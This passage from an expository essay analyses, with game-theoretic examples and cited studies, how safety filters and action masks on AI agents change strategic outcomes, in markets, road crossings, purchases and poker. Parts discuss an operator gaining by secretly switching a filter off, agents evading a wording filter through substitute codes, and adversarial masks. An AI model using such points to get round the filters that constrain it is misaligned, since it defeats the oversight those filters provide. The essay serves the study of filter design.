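Suppose a filter stops the first firm's agent from producing less than 1/4. The rival cuts its output to 1/8, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031, which is what it would earn as a Stackelberg leader. If the filter instead stops the agent from producing more than 1/8, the rival expands to 3/16, and the first firm's profit falls to 3/128, or about 0.023.

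Safety filters probably resemble the upper limit more often, because they tend to block the more aggressive action. That hurts the agent in this market because its rival responds by expanding. When firms compete on price, a rival often responds by raising its own price, so the filter can help the agent. Suppose production is free and each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Both charge 2/3 in equilibrium and earn about 0.444. If a filter stops one firm from charging less than 5/7 (about 0.714), that firm charges 5/7 and its rival raises its price to about 0.679. The filtered firm now earns about 0.446 and its rival about 0.460. Both firms gain at their customers' expense, and the unfiltered firm gains more.

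Some games offer no gains of this kind. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, model a commitment as a cut that removes some of a player's own later moves, much as a mask does. In one of their examples, however, the cut does help. One player decides whether to give another a coin, and the second player can then trigger a nuclear catastrophe. If the second player can choose freely, the threat is not credible, so the first keeps the coin. If the second player can remove its own option to do nothing after a refusal, it gets the coin.

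Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its subgame-perfect payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, in any order. They compare two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can commit to a strategy that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that arrived, which makes the buyer lose a deposit. Checking for resilience is efficient in two-player games where players see every earlier move, but intractable in general.

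Resilience means that an agent can't gain by restricting its own options, but a mask can still harm the agent. For example, a game is resilient if all players prefer the same outcome and already reach it, but a mask could make that outcome impossible.

### Users who misinform their own agents

By giving their own agents false information, users can get the benefits of a commitment without a mask. Kolumbus and Nisan study users who each report their payoffs to a low-regret learning agent that plays a repeated game for them. In the game with Top and Bottom, the row user could tell their agent that Bottom's payoff is always zero. The agent would learn to play Top, the other agent would learn to respond with Left, and the row user would get 5 instead of 4.

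Kolumbus and Nisan study two-player games in which one user has a dominant strategy. They prove that this user gains by misreporting its payoffs if it can misreport enough of them and if the outcome it could reach as a Stackelberg leader differs from the truthful equilibrium.

In the paper's example, Top gives the row user a true payoff of 1 against Left and 3 against Right, while Bottom gives 2 and 4. Bottom is dominant, so the other agent responds with Left and the user gets 2. If the user instead tells its agent that Top's payoff against Left is 5, the agents' average play approaches a mixed equilibrium in which the row agent chooses Top half the time and the column agent chooses Left a quarter of the time. The user's true payoff is then 3, the average of 2.5 from Top and 3.5 from Bottom.

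The user gains even more by reporting a larger false payoff. If the user reports a payoff of c, the column agent chooses Left with probability 1/(c − 1). As c grows, this probability approaches zero and the user's payoff approaches 3.5. A mask that removed Bottom would get the user only 3. The false report does better because it makes the user's agent mix between Top and Bottom, which a mask cannot do.

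The other user can misreport too. In this example, the payoffs then approach 3 for the row user and 4 for the column user, so both do better than if they had told the truth. In the market example, both do worse. A firm that reports a cost of 3/8 instead of 1/2 makes its agent produce 1/4, and it earns the leader's profit of 1/32 if its rival is truthful. When both firms misreport, they settle on a reported cost of 2/5, and each earns 1/50 instead of the 1/36 it would earn if both were truthful.

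These results suggest that users may want their own agents restricted for reasons unrelated to safety. The results are mathematical and describe long-run averages, so they don't show how often real users mislead their agents.

### The road-crossing game

A car that must brake for pedestrians is a simple example of an agent with a one-sided filter. Suppose a pedestrian decides whether to wait or cross while an approaching car decides whether to go or yield. The pedestrian's payoff is listed first.

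| | Car: Go | Car: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian: Wait** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Pedestrian: Cross** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |

The game has two equilibria without randomisation, and neither involves a collision. In one, the pedestrian waits and the car goes. In the other, the pedestrian crosses and the car yields.

If an output filter makes the car brake whenever a person is in the road, crossing always earns the pedestrian 3 and the car 1, whatever the car had planned to do. Waiting earns the pedestrian 1, so crossing is strictly dominant. This removes the equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits and the car goes first, even though the filter would never have had to act in it. As with the unused punishments in repeated games, the blocked action mattered only because the pedestrian took it into account.

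How much the car loses from the filter depends on what would have happened without it. If the pedestrian would have waited, the car's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the pedestrian's rises from 1 to 3. If the pedestrian would have crossed anyway, nothing changes. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the car goes and the pedestrian crosses, each with probability 2/13. They then collide in about 2.4 per cent of encounters, and each has an expected payoff of 1. If they would have played this way, the filter prevents the collisions and raises the pedestrian's payoff to 3, while the car's expected payoff stays at 1.

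### What the models predict for self-driving cars

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse who gives way at crosswalks. He argued that self-driving cars will avoid risk by design, so pedestrians will be able to step out in front of them with impunity. According to a summary from his university, UC Santa Cruz, this could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, but it could also slow the cars in cities enough to discourage people from adopting them.

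*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a pedestrian and a car approaching a crossing over a series of turns. On each turn, both choose whether to move slowly or fast. Slowing down loses time, but arriving together is much worse for both. If each can judge the other's intentions only from the other's position, their best strategies leave some chance of a collision.

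*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) explains that a car that always yields makes no progress on a busy street if all pedestrians take advantage of it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A small chance that the car won't yield is enough to make some pedestrians wait, and that chance can be very small if a collision is bad enough. In the road-crossing game, if the pedestrian lost 10,000 instead of 10 in a collision, waiting would be as good as crossing once the car had a 1 in 5,000 chance of going.

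These predictions apply to people who understand the car's behaviour and respond optimally to it. We can't use them to estimate how many real pedestrians will do so.

### How people behave in experiments

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the turn-based model with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to each cross 20 times in front of a small self-driving car that sometimes yielded. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to walk in small steps. A passenger could stop the car at any time.

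Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer to the car, as the model predicts. They went first in 57 per cent of the moments when pedestrian and car were on course to collide. The experimenters moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so that figure doesn't measure how people would behave on a street. The experiment also had no car that always yielded, so it can't show how much more often people would step out in front of one.

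The study includes a small piece of direct evidence about filters. The passenger held a switch that worked like an output filter, and had to make three emergency stops with it. The participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the switch.

Other experiments have tested whether people take advantage of a cooperative AI. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people in the United States played one round of a game for money, either with another person or with an AI that cooperated as often as human players had. In one of the games, Trust, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*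 (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Game | Country | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
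| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |

The American participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. In the stag hunt, where a player can't gain by betraying a cooperative partner, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The evidence is strongest for the Trust game, in which the second player already knows its partner has cooperated. The differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken were significant in one-tailed tests but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in two-tailed tests.

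Neither Japanese difference was statistically significant. Among people who had exploited an AI, those in Japan also felt guiltier about it than those in the United States, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. A designer therefore can't assume that people everywhere will exploit a restrained machine to the same degree.

The AI in these experiments was free to defect, and participants knew this. The results show that some people are more willing to exploit a machine than a person, which could make a filter worse for the agent. The experiments didn't test how people respond when they learn that a machine can't retaliate.

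### Evidence from real roads

Studies of how people behave around self-driving cars have produced differing results. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes three earlier studies in which human drivers followed automated cars more closely than they followed other cars. One used data recorded by Waymo's robotaxis. In another, a field experiment, drivers also accepted smaller gaps, which the researchers attributed to drivers exploiting the automated car's defensive behaviour. Drivers might also follow more closely because they find automated cars more predictable, so a short following distance alone doesn't prove exploitation.

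The evidence on pedestrians comes mostly from simulations and surveys. According to *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 people in an Australian survey said they were more likely to make a risky crossing in front of a self-driving car than in front of a human driver. But in a virtual-reality experiment in France, 60 people hesitated before crossing in front of self-driving cars. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) surveyed 153 people and found that 41 per cent would wait for a driverless car to stop before crossing, compared with 30 per cent if the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians. People who wait aren't treating the car's braking as guaranteed, though they may become bolder with experience.

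Crash statistics suggest that Waymo's cars are safe, but they don't show whether people push in front of them. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco.

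Waymo's change to its cars' behaviour is the best sign that yielding puts them at a disadvantage. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A Waymo product director told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. This fits the theory, but passive cars can also get stuck behind delivery trucks and at busy junctions when nobody is exploiting them. The cars also didn't always yield before the change became news. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a journalist who recorded more than a dozen cases of Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk.

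These findings make it plausible that people sometimes exploit cautious vehicles. They don't show pedestrians bringing robotaxis to a standstill, and none comes from a comparison of how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets.

### Can a restrained agent protect itself?

People may not be able to exploit the filter if they don't know which cars have it. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball's prediction depends on pedestrians being able to tell, because those who can't may wait to be safe. This protection is weak for robotaxis, which people can recognise by their roof sensors, and it shrinks as self-driving cars become more common.

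Reputation can help only if the restrained agent has some way to act on it. In the road-crossing game, a pedestrian who crosses gets 3 whatever the filtered car does, so the car can't use its memory of past behaviour to deter the pedestrian. A software agent, however, can often refuse to deal with someone. Suppose defection is masked for the first agent in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, but that agent can walk away, which gives both agents 1. If it expects its partner to defect, it walks away and gets 1 instead of 0, so it no longer loses anything from the mask. If the two meet repeatedly, it can threaten to leave for good after a defection. The partner then faces the same choice as under grim trigger, so it cooperates if its discount factor is at least 1/2.

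How easily an agent can be exploited therefore depends a great deal on its default action. An agent is easy to exploit if it has to keep cooperating when its filter blocks a harmful response, but if it can pause or leave instead, it may not need a harmful response at all, as long as it doesn't lose too much by leaving.

Legal penalties can also replace the car's lost threat. In the road-crossing game, a pedestrian gains 2 by crossing in front of a filtered car, so an expected penalty of more than 2 makes waiting the better choice. If the authorities catch one offender in a hundred, the fine has to be worth more than 200. Cameras on the cars could raise the chance of a penalty, but only if someone identifies the pedestrian and enforces the fine. Where pedestrians have the right of way, crossing is legal, so no penalty applies.

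Camara and Fox discuss milder sanctions that the car itself could impose, such as sounding its horn, spraying water or driving uncomfortably close. They reason that a car could replace a tiny risk of serious harm with a small but much more frequent unpleasantness. But to deter the pedestrian, the sanction still has to outweigh what the pedestrian gains by crossing. In the road-crossing game, a horn that lowers the payoff from crossing by 0.5 leaves it at 2.5, which is still better than the 1 from waiting.

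Soni and Fox estimated that their participants acted as if a collision or near miss were about as bad as losing three seconds. A penalty of that size might stop someone from stepping out to save two seconds, but not to save ten. The estimate probably understates the deterrent effect on a real street, because participants knew the car was slow and that someone could stop it. Deliberately making pedestrians uncomfortable also raises legal and ethical problems. Camara and Fox say its legal status is unclear, and that a death caused by deliberately programmed collisions could count as murder.

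A car can also keep the emergency brake but drive more assertively before anyone steps into the road. If it moves into the crossing first, the pedestrian's best response is to wait, and the brake never has to engage. This recovers some of the car's lost advantage without threatening to hit anyone, and Waymo's more assertive driving may work partly this way. But some of the pedestrians who wait may have had the right to go first.

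## Does it matter which agents know about the filter?

When a restriction helps or hurts an agent, it is often because of how other agents respond, and they can respond only to what they know or can infer. The result depends on whether the other agents know about the filter, whether the filtered agent knows about it, and whether each knows what the other knows. Here, an agent knows about a filter if it takes the filter into account when choosing.

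### A purchase with a spending cap

A buyer's agent wants a good that is worth 150 to its user and costs the seller 60. The seller makes one final offer, which the agent can accept or refuse. If the agent accepts any offer that leaves its user no worse off, then without a filter the seller asks for 150 and the agent accepts.

Suppose an output filter blocks any payment above 100. A seller that knows about this cap asks for 100, but one that doesn't still asks for 150, so the filter blocks the payment and no trade takes place.

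| | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No cap** | 150 | 0 | 90 |
| **Visible cap of 100** | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| **Hidden cap of 100** | no trade | 0 | 0 |

With a final offer, it makes no difference whether the buyer's agent knows about its own cap, because the filter blocks any payment above the cap either way. An agent that knows could tell the seller, but a buyer without a cap would gain by making the same claim, so the seller needs better evidence, such as an independent audit.

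The agents' beliefs about each other's knowledge matter if the buyer has to act first. Suppose the buyer's agent must spend 10 to request an offer. If it knows that the seller knows about the cap, it spends the 10, pays 100 and gains 40. If it thinks the seller doesn't know, it expects an offer of 150, which its own filter would block. It therefore never asks, and the trade fails even though both sides know about the cap.

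A seller may know only the share of buyers who have the cap, q. Asking for 100 earns the seller 40 from every buyer, while asking for 150 earns 90 from each buyer without a cap and nothing from the rest. The seller asks for 100 when 40 ≥ 90(1 − q), which means q is at least 5/9. Above that share, buyers without a cap also pay only 100, so they benefit from other buyers' filters. Below it, the seller asks everyone for 150 and buyers with a cap can't trade.

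The spending cap works best when other agents know about it, because it blocks a concession. If a filter blocks a threat, the filtered agent does better when others don't know about it, as with pedestrians who wait because they can't tell which cars have to brake. Likewise, in the repeated game with the harmful action H, a partner that doesn't know H is masked still has a reason to cooperate until someone tests the threat.

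### Commitments that others observe imperfectly

Commitment can help an agent because others respond to it, but they may see it only imperfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in this observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. The game with Top and Bottom shows why. Against a fixed response, the row player earns 1 more from Bottom than from Top. But if the row player moves first and the column player sees the move, the row player does better with Top. The column player answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right, because each answer earns it 1 more than the alternative. The row player therefore gets 5 from Top and 4 from Bottom.

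Now suppose the column player sees only a signal of the move, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

If neither player randomises, Top can't be part of an equilibrium. If the column player were certain that the row player chooses Top, it would treat any signal of Bottom as an error and still choose Left. The row player could then switch to Bottom and get 6. The only equilibrium without randomisation is Bottom with Right, which gives the row player 4, the same as if the column player had seen no signal. This holds for any error rate above zero.

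Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. Write ε for the chance that the signal is wrong. The row player chooses Top with probability 1 − ε. The column player chooses Left after a signal of Top, and after a signal of Bottom it chooses Left with probability

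$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

A signal of Bottom now has two equally likely explanations. Either the row player chose Top and the signal was wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)ε, or it chose Bottom and the signal was right, which has probability ε(1 − ε). The column player is therefore indifferent between Left and Right and willing to randomise. It chooses Left less often after a signal of Bottom, which gives the row player a reason to choose Top. The row player's average payoff is about 4.99 with an error rate of 1 per cent and about 4.88 with an error rate of 10 per cent.

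The equilibrium without randomisation still exists, so with noise, the value of commitment depends on which equilibrium is selected. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a selection theory that picks the mixed equilibrium close to 5.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the two predictions with people, who played a game with the same incentives and changed partners every round. The table shows how many first movers chose the action corresponding to Top, which is worth choosing only as a commitment.

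| Signal accuracy | First movers | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 99%, five rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 90%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Noise of 10 per cent in the signal discouraged first movers from committing at first, but most came to rely on commitment with experience. Second movers mostly treated the signal as accurate. When it showed the commitment action, only 16 of their 212 responses matched the prediction of Bagwell's equilibrium. The samples are small, and AI agents that reason more strictly about equilibrium might trust the signal less than these students did.

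Later papers differ on how widely the reply applies. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that for almost all payoffs, equilibria with small noise come close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, finds an exception. When the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price, mixed equilibria with noise can't approximate the outcomes of perfect observation.

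Commitment can also lose its value if observing the leader's action is costly. Morgan and Vardy (2013) find in *The Fragility of Commitment* that, in many standard games, even a small observation cost gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could observe the action. A follower that is sure what the leader did has no reason to pay to observe it, so the leader can deviate unseen. But in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) models contests in which the follower can pay for a more precise signal, and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

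### Why a filter imposed from outside is different

Bagwell's argument applies only if the leader can secretly choose Bottom while others expect Top. A mask on Bottom removes that choice. If the column player is sure the mask is in place, it chooses Left even without a signal of the row player's move.

Noise about whether the mask exists is also less damaging. Suppose a share r of row players have the mask for reasons unrelated to this game, such as a legal requirement. Row players with the mask choose Top and the others choose Bottom. The column player sees a notice about the mask that is wrong with probability ε. When the notice reports a mask, Left is a best response if

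$$r(1-\varepsilon)\ \ge\ (1-r)\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r\ge\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the notice is convincing as long as at least 1 per cent of row players have the mask. The column player has a reason to trust the notice because some agents have the mask and others don't.

Checking is worthwhile for the same reason. In the purchase, a seller who thinks that 5/9 of buyers have a cap expects to earn 40. If it knew each buyer's cap before making an offer, it would earn about 62 on average, so it would pay up to about 22 for the information.

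This difference disappears if the agent's operator can quietly switch the filter off. The operator is then in the position of Bagwell's leader. If everyone believes the filter is always on, they ignore signs that it is off, so the operator gains by switching it off. A filter is a more reliable commitment if someone other than the operator controls it, or if the operator has its own reasons to keep it on.

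Even a fully visible filter usually determines only part of what the agent will do, because the agent can still choose among the remaining actions. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies commitments that others can observe only in part. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier) analyses leaders who can commit only to certain subsets of their actions. If these subsets are separate ranges that together cover every action, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get by moving simultaneously and what it would get with full commitment. With other collections of subsets, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff from moving simultaneously.

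### What others can infer from refusals

Agents that nobody has told about a filter may discover it from an agent's behaviour. Suppose the seller in the purchase can keep making offers. It starts out thinking that 10 per cent of buyers have a cap of 100. A buyer with the cap always refuses 150, while a buyer without one refuses a quarter of the time for unrelated reasons. After n refusals, the probability that the buyer has a cap is

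$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.25^{\,n}}.$$

This rises to 31 per cent after one refusal and 64 per cent after two. If the seller judges each offer separately, it asks for 150 again after the first refusal, because that earns about 47 on average, compared with 40 from asking for 100. After the second refusal, asking for 150 earns about 24 on average, so the seller asks for 100.

In repeated purchases, a seller can work out the cap. If the agent accepts every price that its filter allows, the seller can halve the range of possible caps with each offer. Seven offers are enough to locate a cap between 60 and 150 to within 1.

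Buyers without a cap may refuse high offers to look as if they had one. Accepting 150 earns them nothing, so they lose nothing by refusing it. Suppose one refusal is enough to bring the price down to 100 in the next round, and a buyer without a cap weights the next round's gain by 0.9. Refusing is then worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 to that buyer, so it refuses any price above 105, which would leave it with less than 45. If every buyer without a cap refused high offers, the seller would learn nothing from a refusal.

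Other agents can't detect a mask from behaviour if it blocks only actions the agent wouldn't have used anyway. In the C, D, H game, an agent that can't play H looks the same as one that can as long as both players cooperate. The difference shows when a player defects and the expected punishment doesn't follow. Agents that learn only from past behaviour may therefore discover a spending cap quickly, but learn late or never that another agent can't punish them.

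### Agents that don't know about their own filter

A coding agent that receives a reason for each denial can learn about its filter and plan around it. An agent whose filter silently replaces its actions may misjudge what those actions do. In the road-crossing game, suppose a car learns by trial and error while an emergency brake overrides it whenever someone is in the road. With the brake, going earns the same as yielding when the pedestrian crosses and more when the pedestrian waits, so the car learns that going is never worse. If someone then removes the brake and pedestrians still cross, the car hits them.

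Early experiments on removing masks after training used masks that block illegal moves, which are easier to study than safety restrictions. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small real-time strategy game, with a mask that limited which units they could select. With the mask, agents scored 40 on every map size. Removing the mask after training lowered the score to 33.5 on a 4 × 4 map, 25.9 on a 10 × 10 map and about 17 on the two largest maps. On the 16 × 16 map, the agents without the mask chose an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They still did far better than agents trained with penalties for illegal moves, which scored at most 1 on the three larger maps.

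Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drop in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their strongest type of agent scored 45.6 with the mask used in training and −0.9 without it. The mask had always excluded illegal moves, so the network had never needed to learn when a move was legal.

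Training without a mask causes a different problem. In Craftax, an agent can go down to the next level only from a staircase. Everywhere else the action is useless, so training makes it less likely. The network uses the same parameters in every situation, so the action also becomes less likely at staircases that the agent hasn't reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified policy with n actions that starts with equal probabilities. If an action is useless everywhere the agent has been but useful in a new situation s\*, then after T training updates

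$$\pi_T(a\mid s^{*})\ \le\ \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

K_T is the total effect of all the updates so far, and it grows faster when the network represents the old and new situations similarly. In the experiment, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agents eventually recovered and scored 43.9 without a mask.

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a network with the mask on while teaching it to predict which actions were legal. When its predictions replaced the true mask, it scored 43.2. This suggests that an agent needs practice in recognising forbidden actions if it must behave well when a safety filter fails. But neither study tested how other agents respond. In Huang and Ontañón's game, the opponent's units didn't move, and Zabounidis and colleagues used only single-agent tasks, including Craftax.

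### Masks designed to do harm

In the May 2026 preprint *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) tested masks against opponents that also learn. Kujur trained an attacker to remove actions from one player, the victim, in two-player games. The victim sees only the remaining actions and doesn't know that any were removed. The attacker and the victim train in turns. The victim plays 500 games under the current mask, then the attacker adjusts the mask to lower the victim's score. This cycle repeats 20 to 25 times.

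Most of the tests use Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds and, in its basic form, six cards. Kujur also made larger versions with up to 40 cards. The table shows the average winnings per hand of the victim, a neural network that estimates the value of each action.

| Cards | Situations the victim can face | No mask | Random mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
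| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

The learned mask did more damage because it targeted important decisions. In the six-card game, the victim lost 1.03 per hand under a random mask that restricted the same number of situations, about 65, compared with 2.32 under the learned mask. Kujur approximates the damage from each restricted decision as the chance of reaching it multiplied by the value lost by taking the forced action instead of the best one. The approximation ignores how a mask in one situation affects play elsewhere.

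Removing actions also did more harm than changing them after the victim had chosen. In Kuhn poker, an attacker trained to replace the victim's actions cost it 0.24 per hand, while one trained to remove them cost it 1.01. But each decision in Kuhn poker has only two options, so removing one leaves the victim with no choice. When the masks covered all six decisions, a random mask did almost as much damage as a learned one.

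Results outside poker also depended on which actions the mask removed. In a chase on a 5 × 5 grid, the victim's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58 under the learned mask, but a mask that always removed "up" had almost no effect because the victim found other routes. In a resource-collecting game, always removing "up" raised the victim's score by 0.32. Masking a player's actions can't raise that player's equilibrium payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, so the agents probably weren't playing an equilibrium.

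The timing of the mask gives some evidence about the opponent's response. In six-card Leduc poker, a victim that trained normally and was masked only at the end lost 0.58 per hand. When training continued under the mask, it lost 2.65. Practice should help the victim, so the opponent probably caused the larger loss by learning to exploit the missing actions. The evidence from Kuhn poker is weaker. The victim lost 0.98 per hand against a learning opponent and 0.84 against a frozen one, and the margins of error overlap.

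A safety designer isn't trying to hurt the agent, so these losses don't predict how much an ordinary filter would hurt it. But a safety filter also acts at particular moments, often when the forbidden action would have been the most profitable, so tests that remove actions at random could underestimate its effect. Training with random actions missing was also of limited help. Victims trained this way lost 1.82 per hand, compared with 2.45 after standard training, a difference within the margins of error.

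### Training against filtered opponents

Filters can also affect agents that don't have one, because an agent that trains only against filtered opponents may learn a strategy that fails against an unfiltered one. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) studied the same problem in poker programs. Full poker was too large to solve, so programmers solved a simplified version with fewer bet sizes and used the solution in the real game. Solving a less simplified version could produce a weaker strategy, although the programmers expected a stronger one.

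Waugh and colleagues illustrate this with a small zero-sum game. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's best strategy is to choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an average of at least 16/3 (about 5.33). If it instead trains against an opponent that can choose only a or b, any strategy that chooses B at least 5/8 of the time is optimal. Against an unrestricted opponent, each of these strategies guarantees an average of at least 3.75.

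Now suppose the training opponent can also choose c, so the training game is closer to the full game. The row player's only optimal strategy is to choose B with probability 6/11. Against an opponent that can choose d, this guarantees only about 3.27. Adding c makes A more attractive, but without d in training, the row player can't learn how risky A is.

Giving the learning agent more actions can have the same effect. If the row player can choose only B and trains against c, it gets 5, and it never gets less than 5 in the full game. If it can also choose A, it learns to play A against c and gets 8, but it then gets 0 if the opponent chooses d.

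Waugh and colleagues measured the effect in a version of Leduc poker with twelve bet sizes. They used exploitability, which is the amount above the game's normal value that a perfect opponent could win from a strategy, given here in thousandths of a chip per hand.

| Player's bets in training | Opponent's bets in training | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| All-in only | All-in only | 238.0 |
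| All-in and pot-sized | All-in and pot-sized | 373.3 |
| Four sizes | Four sizes | 94.0 |
| All twelve sizes | All-in only | 247.7 |
| All-in only | All twelve sizes | 5.7 |

Adding a pot-sized bet for both players made the strategy more exploitable, but allowing four bet sizes made it less exploitable. Restricting the opponent in training increased exploitability far more than restricting the player did. Waugh and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, giving the player more options in training never makes its strategy more exploitable if the training opponent has every action it will have in the full game.

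Some of the weakness arises because programs commonly treat an unfamiliar bet as the nearest familiar one. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron show in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* that this can make a player very exploitable, and that choosing at random among similar familiar bets, with closer ones more likely, significantly reduces the problem. An agent trained only with filtered partners may likewise misinterpret an unfamiliar action.

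The same mismatch can occur when agents have a common interest. Suppose a filter stops every training partner in the Trust game from taking the 100 points. The first player then learns to always trust, which earns it 70 instead of the 30 it gets by ending the game. But it gets 0 if it trusts an unfiltered partner that takes the 100. If all unfiltered partners take the 100, trusting everyone earns more on average than ending the game only when more than 3/7 of partners (about 43 per cent) have the filter.

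## What changes when the filter blocks messages?

The blocked actions discussed so far, such as a price war or a payment above a cap, change payoffs directly, but most messages don't. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct effect on payoffs, that listeners can't verify and that don't bind the speaker. Cheap talk affects the outcome only through what listeners infer from it, and they may be able to infer the same thing from a different statement.

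### Blocking a wording

Suppose one agent knows which of two roads is open, north or south, and each is equally likely. It sends a message to a second agent, which then picks a road. Both agents earn 1 if that road is open and 0 if it isn't. If the first agent names the open road and the second believes it, both always earn 1.

Suppose a filter blocks the word "north". The first agent can say "south" when the south road is open and stay silent when the north road is. If the second agent knows about the filter, it takes silence to mean north, and both still earn 1. If it doesn't know, it has to guess whenever it hears nothing, and they earn 0.75 on average. To stop the information from getting through, the filter would have to leave only one possible message, such as silence, and the agents would then earn 0.5 on average.

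The default action can also reveal the blocked message. If the filter replaces "north" with a notice that it has withheld a message, the second agent learns from the notice that the north road is open.

In a cheap-talk game, blocking messages can't create new equilibrium outcomes. Any equilibrium of the game with the filter is also an equilibrium without it, as long as listeners treat each blocked message as another way of saying something the filter allows, because then no speaker gains by sending a blocked message. Blocking removes an outcome only if it leaves fewer distinct messages than the outcome requires, which is two in the road example.

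Agents that write text rarely run out of distinct messages, even when a filter blocks some. An agent that can open each message with either "Hi" or "Hello" can send 1,024 different signals in ten messages, but the listener has to know the code. Agents trained on human language share the ordinary meanings of words, so blocking the ordinary wording can cause misunderstandings until they settle on a replacement. A filter on wording can therefore change which equilibrium agents reach even if it doesn't remove any equilibria.

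### Blocking false statements

A filter has a much larger effect if it blocks statements because they are false. Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. If the seller can claim anything, it will make whichever claim brings the highest price, whatever the true quality. If that claim is always 3, the buyer learns nothing from it and pays the average, 2.

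Now suppose a filter blocks false claims but allows silence, and the buyer knows this. A seller with quality 3 says so and gets 3. The buyer then infers that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2, which is worth 1.5 on average, so a seller with quality 2 does better by disclosing it. Only a seller with quality 1 stays silent, and the buyer pays 1. The buyer therefore learns the quality in every case.

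Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this result in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom models a salesman who may conceal information but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law requires truth in advertising. The salesman may make true but vague statements. In the example, "at least 2" is true of qualities 2 and 3, but a sceptical buyer who hears it pays only 2 for the product.

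Milgrom's proof, which he credits largely to Grossman, starts from the fact that every seller can prove its quality, so none accepts less than its quality is worth. The buyer pays expected quality, so prices must average 2 across the three types. The qualities also average 2, so each seller gets exactly what its quality is worth.

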